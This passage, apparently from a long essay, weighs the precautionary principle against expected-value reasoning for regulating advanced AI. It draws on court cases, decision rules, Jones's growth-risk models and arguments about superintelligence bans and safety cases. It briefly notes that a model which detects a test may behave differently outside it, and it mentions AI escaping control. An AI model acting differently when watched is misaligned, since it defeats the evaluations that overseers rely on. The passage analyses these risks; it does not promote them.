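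Pfizer lost, even though the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk and not advised a ban. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the committee's advice did not bind the Council. But officials who depart from such advice must give reasons, and Segnana notes that the reasons must be at least as scientific as the advice. Antibiotic resistance is almost impossible to reverse, which helped the Council's case.

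A regulator applying this test to AI could not ban a model just because someone had imagined it escaping human control. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could produce some building blocks of a browser attack would be much better grounds for restricting the model's use in hacking. Extinction is a harder case because researchers can test for some of the abilities a dangerous system would need, but the claim that those abilities would lead to catastrophe still rests on argument. The Council had studies suggesting that resistance could pass from animals to people, and it is unclear whether a court would consider a chain of reasoning about future AI systems equally solid.

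### A rule that forbids every option

Sunstein's best-known objection is to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulating any possible danger to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He thinks the rule's failure to give any guidance is a worse fault than the strictness people usually complain about. Restrictions create risks too, so a regulator who followed the rule consistently would have to forbid the activity, the restriction, and everything in between.

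Precautions can create risks of their own. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal. In 2001 American officials were considering a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would force some local water companies to close, and that people would then dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

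Sunstein argues that many people think the precautionary principle tells them what to do because they look at only one of the risks. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and technology is suspect. They also notice dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves.

The objection applies to a model that finds security flaws. If a company releases it, attackers may use it. If the company holds it back, hospitals may leave flaws unfixed that the model would have found. Under the strong version, a regulator could permit neither choice. This is a serious problem for a literal reading of the Wingspread statement, but a minor one for the Rio Declaration, which leaves governments free to compare the risks. Defenders of precaution have therefore looked for versions that would sometimes require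 action without also forbidding it.

### Holding the remedy to the same standard

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a precaution must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

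Suppose the rule is to block anything that could, on credible evidence, kill a million people, and tests put a new model in that category. Suppose also that the model would save 10,000 lives a year, as in the earlier medical example. A six-week delay would lead to about 1,150 deaths, far fewer than a million, so the same rule allows the delay. A permanent ban would lead to a million deaths over a century, so the rule forbids it if the evidence for those deaths is as credible as the evidence for the catastrophe. Efficiency also rules out requiring six weeks of testing if two would remove the danger just as well.

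Steel's answer works because it requires more than a possible harm to trigger the rule. Most restrictions cause some harm, but few could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so a rule triggered only by catastrophes will usually allow them. Its weakness is the choice of threshold. With a limit of 1,000 deaths instead of a million, the rule would also forbid the six-week delay, and the regulator would be paralysed again. Steel's requirements reveal this problem but don't determine the right threshold.

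### The worst-case rule and the regret rule

Some defenders of precaution go further and choose without using probabilities at all. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The regret rule, or minimax regret, compares each result with the best result that was available in the same circumstances. The difference is the "regret", and the regulator picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Applied to the invented figures for releasing a model or holding it back, the two rules work like this:

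| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release it | +10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold it back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Releasing the model could lead to a loss of 1,000, while holding it back can never do worse than 0, so a regulator using the worst-case rule holds it back. Regret is measured by comparing each choice with the best one in the same column. If the model is safe, holding it back misses a gain of 10. If the model is dangerous, releasing it leaves the regulator 1,000 worse off. Holding back has the smaller maximum regret, so a regulator using the regret rule also holds the model back.

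Neither calculation used the probability that the model is dangerous. If that probability were one in a billion, releasing the model would gain almost 10 units on average, but both rules would still favour holding it back. Critics find this absurd. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone who turns down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York because the flight to Chicago might crash. Someone who always followed the worst-case rule would rarely leave home, even though staying there can also end in disaster.

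But Harsanyi's traveller knows that planes rarely crash. Defenders of the worst-case rule recommend it for deep uncertainty, where it helps that the rule doesn't require agreement on a probability. Neither a company that wants to sell a model nor a campaign group can then win the argument by producing a conveniently low or high estimate. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years. He therefore rejects the standard objection that the worst-case rule assumes infinite risk aversion, because that objection assumes the probabilities are known.

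He also thinks that such complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%. If everyone agrees that the probability of a danger is below one in a billion, a rule that ignores this wastes useful information. So the critics are right about well-understood risks, and the defenders have a case only where even a rough range is in dispute.

The two rules can also give different answers when the figures change. If a safe model would bring 2,000 units of benefit instead of 10, the largest regret from holding it back rises to 2,000, and the regret rule favours release. The worst-case rule still favours holding back because it ignores the benefits the regulator gives up. Suppose instead that the figures stay the same but there is a third option, a limited preview that gains 6 if the model is safe and loses only 5 if it is dangerous, because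 the company can quickly switch it off. The preview's largest regret is 5, the lowest of any option, so the regret rule selects it. The worst-case rule still favours holding back, to avoid the possible loss of 5. Someone who wants to be cautious but also count the benefits of AI has good reason to prefer the regret rule.

### When little is lost by caution

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when the worst-case rule is reasonable in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). In his example, which Sunstein quotes, one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You have no idea how likely each outcome is. Almost everyone would choose the second option.

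Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. The rule applies when people lack reliable probabilities, when they care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options have outcomes they can hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, which excludes purely imagined disasters. This requirement is close to the court's position in *Pfizer*.

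For existential risk from AI, it is easy to establish that there are no agreed probabilities and that the outcome would be unacceptable. Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", and a person with an untreatable illness would care about those. But the size of the loss depends on the restriction. Most people would lose very little from six more weeks of testing, so Gardiner's conditions could support it. They would support a permanent ban on advanced AI only if its benefits were minor, which hardly anyone on either side believes.

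Sunstein also objects that the conditions make the rule almost trivial, since a society should obviously remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if doing so costs next to nothing. Hard cases arise when caution is expensive. He imagines a society facing many catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with others that are bad but not catastrophic and up to 90% likely. If it followed the worst-case rule, it might spend everything on the first group and have no money left to prevent the very likely harms in the second.

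Sunstein (2006) nevertheless defends his own version of the precautionary principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, arguing for precautions against worst cases when the outcome could be catastrophic. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a low-probability catastrophe. Politicians also have a motive to delay, because voters bear the burden of a precaution now and may benefit only in the distant future. Deep uncertainty is another reason for precaution. Sunstein still wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what they would lose by avoiding it. He thinks they can often answer roughly without knowing any probabilities.

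A companion principle concerns harm that cannot be undone. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares precaution to buying a financial option, where an investor pays a little now to keep a choice open. Similarly, a government that delays the publication of a model's weights gives up some benefits for a while but can still stop the model if evidence of danger emerges.

By 2024 Sunstein had moved close to the people he once criticised. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case. If societies end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". He still rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which every speculative risk should trigger regulation.

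### Why ruin is different

In a 2014 working paper on the precautionary principle, the former options trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors gave a more mathematical reason for treating catastrophes differently. They distinguish between ordinary losses, from which people can recover, and ruin, which is permanent. If a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles the money nine times out of ten, each bet multiplies the expected fortune by 1.8. But the gambler has only a 35% chance of getting through ten such bets without losing everything.

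The same arithmetic applies to small risks that people take repeatedly. If each exposure has a probability *p* of causing ruin, then:

chance of surviving *n* exposures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each AI release carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 releases is about 37%. Ruin becomes practically certain if releases continue at that risk. Judging each release separately hides this cumulative risk, because one in a thousand may seem acceptable for a single release.

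Taleb and his co-authors limit this argument to harms that can spread through a whole system, as a pandemic does. They consider ordinary risk management enough for nuclear power on a small scale, since a reactor accident does most of its damage locally. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to expose everyone to a systemic risk, because the absence of harm so far does not rule out hidden danger.

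The conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the risk started at one in a thousand and safety research halved it with every release, the total risk would never exceed one in 500. A limited number of risky steps might also be worth taking if they ended some larger danger. The argument is therefore strongest against repeatedly taking the same risk without learning from it.

Regulators also can't use it to determine which technologies carry a risk of ruin. Taleb's group applied it to genetically modified crops, Gardiner applied his own principle to them too, and Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date. Extinction would obviously be ruin, but the critics dispute whether AI has a realistic chance of causing it. The survival formula can't settle that dispute, because someone has to supply *p*.

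### Prohibiting superintelligence

One of the boldest precautionary proposals is a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban that would last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

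This reverses the burden of proof that Thierer places on critics, since nobody may develop a superintelligent system until scientists agree that it is safe. The demand for public support also means that the public could refuse to live with such a system even if every expert were satisfied, much as a town may refuse a safe airport.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME in September, Andrea Miotti (2026) also calls for a ban and urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This directly rejects trial and error. A prohibition would also let officials stop a system without first showing that it was dangerous, and a company would have to persuade them to lift the ban.

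Miotti leads ControlAI, a campaign group whose website, *Superintelligent AI*, asks visitors to take action in support of a prohibition. The group has an interest in alarming the public, just as AI companies have an interest in reassuring it. The Future of Life Institute is also a campaign group. That same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for the race to superintelligence to be reined in. In *Statement*, the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed their talk of pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

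Judged by the three elements, the harm these proposals aim to prevent is as severe as it could be and the action is drastic, so the dispute is mostly about evidence. Supporters can cite the companies' own admissions. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a ControlAI article that Miotti co-wrote, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models. This is evidence of a specific and serious danger and would probably satisfy the *Pfizer* test for restricting that model, but it is weaker evidence that a future superintelligence would escape control.

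A ban also needs a boundary that inspectors can check before anyone crosses it. Inspectors cannot examine a superintelligent system before it exists, so a law would have to use a substitute, such as the amount of computing power in a training run or a model's scores on certain tests. A limit set too low would ban useful software, while one set too high could take effect only after someone had built the system the ban was supposed to prevent.

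### What could count as proof of safety

If proving safety means showing there is no risk at all, the burden can't be met and the prohibition is permanent. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided on the same day as *Pfizer*, the EU's Court of First Instance observed that nobody can prove scientifically that antibiotics in animal feed pose no current or future risk. A workable rule has to require evidence that the risk is below some stated level.

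Testing can provide part of that evidence. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in *N* uses, a tester needs about 3 × *N* independent trials without a failure, or about three million clean tests for a rate below one in a million. Running that many tests is feasible for failures such as a chatbot giving bad advice. Testing is much less useful for catastrophes, because nobody can safely stage a real one and because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

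A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe would make millions of trials unnecessary. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers combine a model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a proof that the system will meet that definition. This could work well for a system with a narrow job, such as controlling a power grid. For a general-purpose system, someone would have to define every kind of harm to humanity precisely. They would also have to describe the world accurately, because a valid proof based on an inaccurate description would still leave people in danger.

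Aviation regulators use a less ambitious standard. They expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test-fly a new aircraft for that long, so engineers test the parts and analyse how failures could combine. The AI equivalent is a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe several ways to build one. A developer could show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it is able to.

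The argument from inability, that a system can't cause a catastrophe, is the easiest to check, but it gets weaker as models improve. A superintelligent system would be capable of causing one almost by definition, so its developer would have to argue that controls would prevent it or that the system could be trusted. Engineers have nothing like aviation's long record of studying failures to support either argument. Reversing the burden of proof would therefore currently come close to banning superintelligence, though for today's models it could mean a demanding but achievable licence.

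The *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves the judgement to scientific consensus, but scientists can agree and be wrong, and a few determined sceptics could block a consensus indefinitely. The European Commission wanted officials to consider credible minority views when deciding whether to act. If officials did the same when deciding whether to lift a ban, they might never lift it.

### Reckless rivals and forgone cures

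Opponents of prohibition can also argue from precaution. If careful developers stop, less careful ones may build the same system first, and people will meanwhile die of diseases that AI might have cured. Sunstein's original objection covers both harms, the first as a substitute risk and the second as a lost benefit.

The argument about rivals can change the result even under the worst-case rule. Suppose that if a careful company holds back, a reckless competitor releases a dangerous model and causes a loss of 1,200, whereas the loss would be 1,000 if the careful company went ahead. Holding back then has the worse outcome, so a regulator using either the worst-case rule or the regret rule would allow the release. This reasoning holds only if the careful company's release makes the rival's conduct less harmful, for instance by providing better defences. If the rival would go ahead in the same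 way regardless, the release adds a second dangerous model. Companies that want to release their products have an obvious reason not to address whether their release would reduce the rival's harm.

The rival problem is a strong objection to a ban in one country but a weaker one to an agreement that binds all the main developers, which is what supporters of prohibition generally want. If governments could not enforce such an agreement, Steel's consistency requirement would count against attempting it.

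A ban limited to superintelligence would still let companies build AI for finding drugs or reading scans, so it would rule out only the additional cures that need a superintelligent system. The benefits of those cures may be enormous, but they are as speculative as the risk of extinction. Supporters of the ban who take that risk seriously should therefore take the possible cures seriously too. By the same standard, critics cannot fairly dismiss extinction as conjecture while treating a superintelligent cure for cancer as an established fact.

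A superintelligent system could conceivably stop an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, so forgoing it could also risk extinction. If extinction is possible whether or not the system is built, the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer either choice, and a regulator has to ask which catastrophe is more likely.

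## The case for weighing expected gains and losses

A regulator who weighs expected gains and losses multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the highest total. American agencies already judge many safety and pollution rules roughly this way, valuing each life saved at about $10 million. For AI, the method requires officials to count both the cures and growth that a restriction would delay and the improbable disasters that More's demand for a "significant probability" could exclude. Unlike the worst-case rule, the method gives a danger less weight the less likely it is.

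### The break-even probability

In the invented figures for releasing a model or holding it back, release gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous, while holding back scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, then:

expected value of release = 10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 10 − 1,010*p*

This is above zero only if *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. In general, if a safe model brings a benefit *B* and a dangerous one a loss *L*, release is better when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). With the benefit fixed at 10, this break-even probability falls quickly as the possible loss grows:

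| Loss if the model is dangerous | Release only if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Two officials can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about release, because one thinks the worst outcome would be far worse. A company that would gain the full 10 but could lose at most 50 before going bankrupt has a much higher threshold, 10/60 or about 17%.

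Critics can object that nobody can supply a value for *p* that everyone accepts. Supporters of the method can answer that a regulator cannot avoid making a judgment about *p*, since anyone who accepts these figures and releases the model is acting as if *p* were below 1%. The regulator also may not need a precise figure. The limited preview, which gains 6 if the model is safe and loses 5 if it is dangerous, has the highest expected value whenever *p* lies between about 0.4% and 55%. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore both choose the preview.

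### How much risk is growth worth?

Calculations in invented units omit the hardest step, measuring prosperity and survival on one scale. The Stanford economist Charles Jones attempted this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that became a journal article in 2024. He asked what chance of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth.

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in American history. Each year of using AI also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

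He values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times what that person consumes in a year. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth about six times consumption, an expected loss of about 6%. The gain is larger, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

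How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for a person's wellbeing:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here *c* is consumption, with today's average set at 1. Death scores 0, and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. The number γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, economists replace the last term with log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

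With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the cumulative risk has reached 4%. With γ at 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2%. The 1% yearly risk behind these results is made up. If it is 2% instead, society should not start at all, even with γ at 1, because 2% of six is already 12%.

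Jones's second model is closer to a single decision about whether to build a powerful system. Society either stays at 2% growth or takes a one-time risk of extinction and grows faster forever if it survives. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Immediate unlimited consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
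| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, an average American is already at 6 and nobody can get above 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 for ever, reaching 7 would be worth a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that improvement anyway, after allowing for the wait, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

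When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. That is a good reason to distrust the 35% figure, but it still leaves a wide range of estimates.

The acceptable risk also differs from person to person, which a single national threshold doesn't reflect. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption to the average American, but only two and a half times their own yearly consumption to someone who consumes half as much. If AI carried a 2% yearly risk, the average American would refuse it, while the poorer person would want to go ahead.

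### Why longer lives change the answer

The last column of the table assumes that AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. With γ at 3, the acceptable risk then rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones writes that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". In his model, a second century of life is worth as much per year as the first, whereas a second car adds less to a person's life than the first.

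He considers a simple world with a fixed number of births each year, where everyone lives equally well for the same number of years. Doubling the length of each life doubles the total amount of life. A planner who cares only about that total, and doesn't discount the future, would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double it.

If AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives the future more weight. If it does, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk, because all later generations benefit from longer lives too. In one of Jones's calculations, which combines unlimited consumption with longer lives, the acceptable risk exceeds 90%.

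Few people would accept that gamble, so its assumptions deserve a close look. The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so longer lives count partly because they make the population larger. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree. The model compares using dangerous AI only with never using it. If safer, more specialised AI could find the same cures a little later, the doubled lifespans would not be a reason to take the risk.

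### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much the United States should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't claim that they gave up the right amount.

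Money can remove only part of the danger, so the answer also depends on what safety spending achieves. Jones uses these inputs:

| Input | Main estimate | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
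| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Under the main estimates, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people also value one future generation as large as today's population, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9%.

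Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third, the best level was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

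The 8.1% figure averages the best choices in worlds where the government knows the inputs. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the average is not a recommended budget. The ranges are also assumptions, and the one for effectiveness is especially shaky. Nobody knows what a year's GDP would buy in AI safety, and researchers could hardly make good use of $2.5 trillion next year. The estimate is better evidence that some large increase in spending would be worthwhile, provided the first few billion dollars noticeably reduce the risk.

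A regulator can apply the same price of life to a single rule. Suppose a testing requirement lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in a million. That reduction is worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion in total, so the requirement passes a cost-benefit test if it costs $1 billion but not if it costs $5 billion.

### Red, amber and green lights

These calculations treat the probability of danger as fixed, but regulators can often test a model before deciding. The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, brings in the tests through signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a real signal from noise. Kaivanto's rule depends on the ratio between the expected costs of the two errors:

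ratio = (chance of safety × cost of a false alarm) / (chance of danger × cost of a missed danger)

If the ratio is small enough, missed dangers outweigh false alarms, and the regulator should give a red light and intervene without waiting for more evidence. If the ratio is large enough, false alarms matter more and the light should be green. In between, the light is amber, and the regulator should wait and monitor.

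As a simplified example, suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones, and that missing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The break-even point is then about a 1% chance of danger. If officials start with a 1% estimate, a failed test raises it to about 8% and a pass lowers it to about 0.1%, so they should follow the test. If they start below 0.1%, even a failed test leaves the estimate under the break-even point, so the light is green whatever the result. If they start above 8%, even a pass leaves the estimate over that point, so the light is red.

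A poor test shrinks the amber range. If the test catches only 60% of dangerous models and flags 40% of safe ones, its result matters only when officials initially put the chance that a model is dangerous between about 0.7% and 1.5%. Outside that range, the result won't change their decision, so they have little reason to wait for it. Kaivanto concludes that when people stop trusting the science, small differences in how they value the two errors can send one group towards removing every restriction and another towards shutting AI down.

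Kaivanto concludes that the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are compatible in their weak forms. Both then require officials to weigh the harm of wrongly allowing a technology against the harm of wrongly stopping it, and neither lets them delay a decision merely because the science is incomplete. The same calculation can favor either decision. The strong forms conflict because each in effect treats one of these errors as infinitely harmful, so no evidence could change the decision. Kaivanto counts Castro and McLaughlin's innovation principle as a strong form, the mirror image of the strictest precaution.

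This is a useful way to find out whether two people disagree about principles. Part of the harmony is true by definition, however, because Kaivanto reads the Rio Declaration's "cost-effective measures" as measures that pass a cost-benefit test. Two regulators who both accept the weak forms can still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about the costs, and Kaivanto acknowledges that interest groups will fight over them.

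The rule also supports regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials with limits on their size and length. A small trial limits the harm from a missed danger, which can move a case from red to amber while officials learn more. But Kaivanto does not think this reasoning extends to general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses and so estimate the losses from the two errors. The rule is therefore easier to apply to a program that reads X-rays than to a frontier model.

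### Astronomical stakes

The loss from a missed danger is far larger if it includes all the people who would never be born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and developed it in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). In a scenario he considered conservative, a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that comes to 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

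In a 2003 paper, Bostrom concluded that people who want to do the most good for everyone, present and future, should make reducing existential risk their main aim. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he called it "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who count every life equally. He also argued that speed matters little by comparison. If the future could last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

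This reasoning has extreme consequences for a regulator. In the earlier medical example, a six-week delay led to about 1,150 deaths. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only one in nine trillion. No test could detect a change that small, and no one could show that the delay would not raise the risk by the same amount, perhaps by helping a reckless rival. If it did, a regulator using the same arithmetic would have to reject the delay.

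In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes his calculations. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to live out Bostrom's scenario. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of doing so would require keeping the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many people who make Bostrom's argument put the current risk about 100,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny improvement in humanity's chances would therefore require an enormous reduction in risk, lasting far beyond the control of anyone alive now.

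Other dangers also shorten the future that a safety measure protects. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries on average after surviving this one. In Bostrom's scenario that would mean four billion further lives, and cutting this century's risk by one in a hundred million would save about 40 lives instead of 100 million. So the more pessimistic people are about the long run, the less they should expect to gain from preventing any one catastrophe. The exception is if the danger is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. Bostrom's figures would then be much more accurate, but anyone relying on them would have to show that the danger will fall this way.

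Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object on political grounds. They think the argument "overshoots" because it would have governments impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They would instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the deaths of people now alive. They argue that this already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Governments could then add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. This leaves open whether voters care enough about those generations, but a public agency has good reason not to decide that for them.

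### When minute probabilities take over

Bostrom's argument is one case of a general problem with expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which multiplies the years by ten again and lowers the probability by another 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give an unimaginably long life if it worked, but the chance of that is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

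Each trade looked sensible, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, meaning that it ranks even a tiny chance of a big enough prize above any certain good. It may be timid, meaning that it sometimes ranks a

slightly safer option higher, however much bigger the riskier prize is. Or it may imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value theory is reckless whenever there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

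Putting a ceiling on value avoids recklessness but leads to timidity. When γ is above 1, Jones's formula caps only how well off one person can be. His planner still adds up people and years without limit, so a large enough future population can outweigh everything else. Capping the value of additional lives would solve that problem, but then, past some point, saving another billion people would hardly matter.

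In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox by treating formal decision theory as a tool that people may set aside when it leads to bad results, as it does when the values are huge. This is sensible advice for a regulator, but it needs a boundary, or an official could drop the method whenever the answer was inconvenient. One reasonable boundary is to stop relying on the calculation when the probabilities are too small for any evidence to bear on them. One in nine trillion is far too small by that standard, but a 1% chance of catastrophe is not, so the objection to minute probabilities gives no reason to ignore a danger that many researchers consider that likely.

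### Fat tails

A disaster can dominate an expected-value calculation even if future generations are left out. Suppose that each time the damage doubles, its probability falls to a quarter. Larger disasters then add less and less to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If the probability only halves with each doubling, every step adds as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

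In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the "dismal theorem", with climate change in mind. People have limited data about unprecedented events, so they cannot rule out extreme outcomes, and the probabilities they assign can have a fat tail, meaning that they shrink slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these imply that the expected benefit of guaranteeing one extra unit of consumption in the future is infinite, so society should be willing to sacrifice almost everything today to provide it.

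Weitzman did not recommend doing so. He took the theorem as a warning that an analyst has to cap the possible loss to get a finite answer, and that the choice of cap may matter more than anything else in the analysis. A cost-benefit study that leaves out the worst cases can therefore be badly wrong even if it looks precise.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption nears zero. If people valued consumption that way, they would pay almost anything to remove the slightest chance of ruin, such as from an asteroid strike, but they don't. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to change course as they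 learned more.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite result depends on an implausible assumption, and for people alive today the loss from AI is limited to about eight billion lives. Jones's models give finite answers because he scores death as zero instead of minus infinity. But Nordhaus's point about changing course is less reassuring for AI, since a dangerous system might leave little time to learn. Weitzman's warning about caps also still applies, because a regulator who counts only the living gets a very different answer from one who counts 10¹⁶ future people. Further testing of a model would not settle which answer is right.

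### Small delays and permanent choices

A regulator can still reach some conclusions without settling these disputes. Suppose officials count only people alive now and ask whether to delay the medical model for six weeks, when the delay would lead to 1,150 deaths. Since extinction would kill eight billion people, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about one in seven million. Aviation regulators already work with much smaller probabilities, and this calculation requires no assumptions about the distant future.

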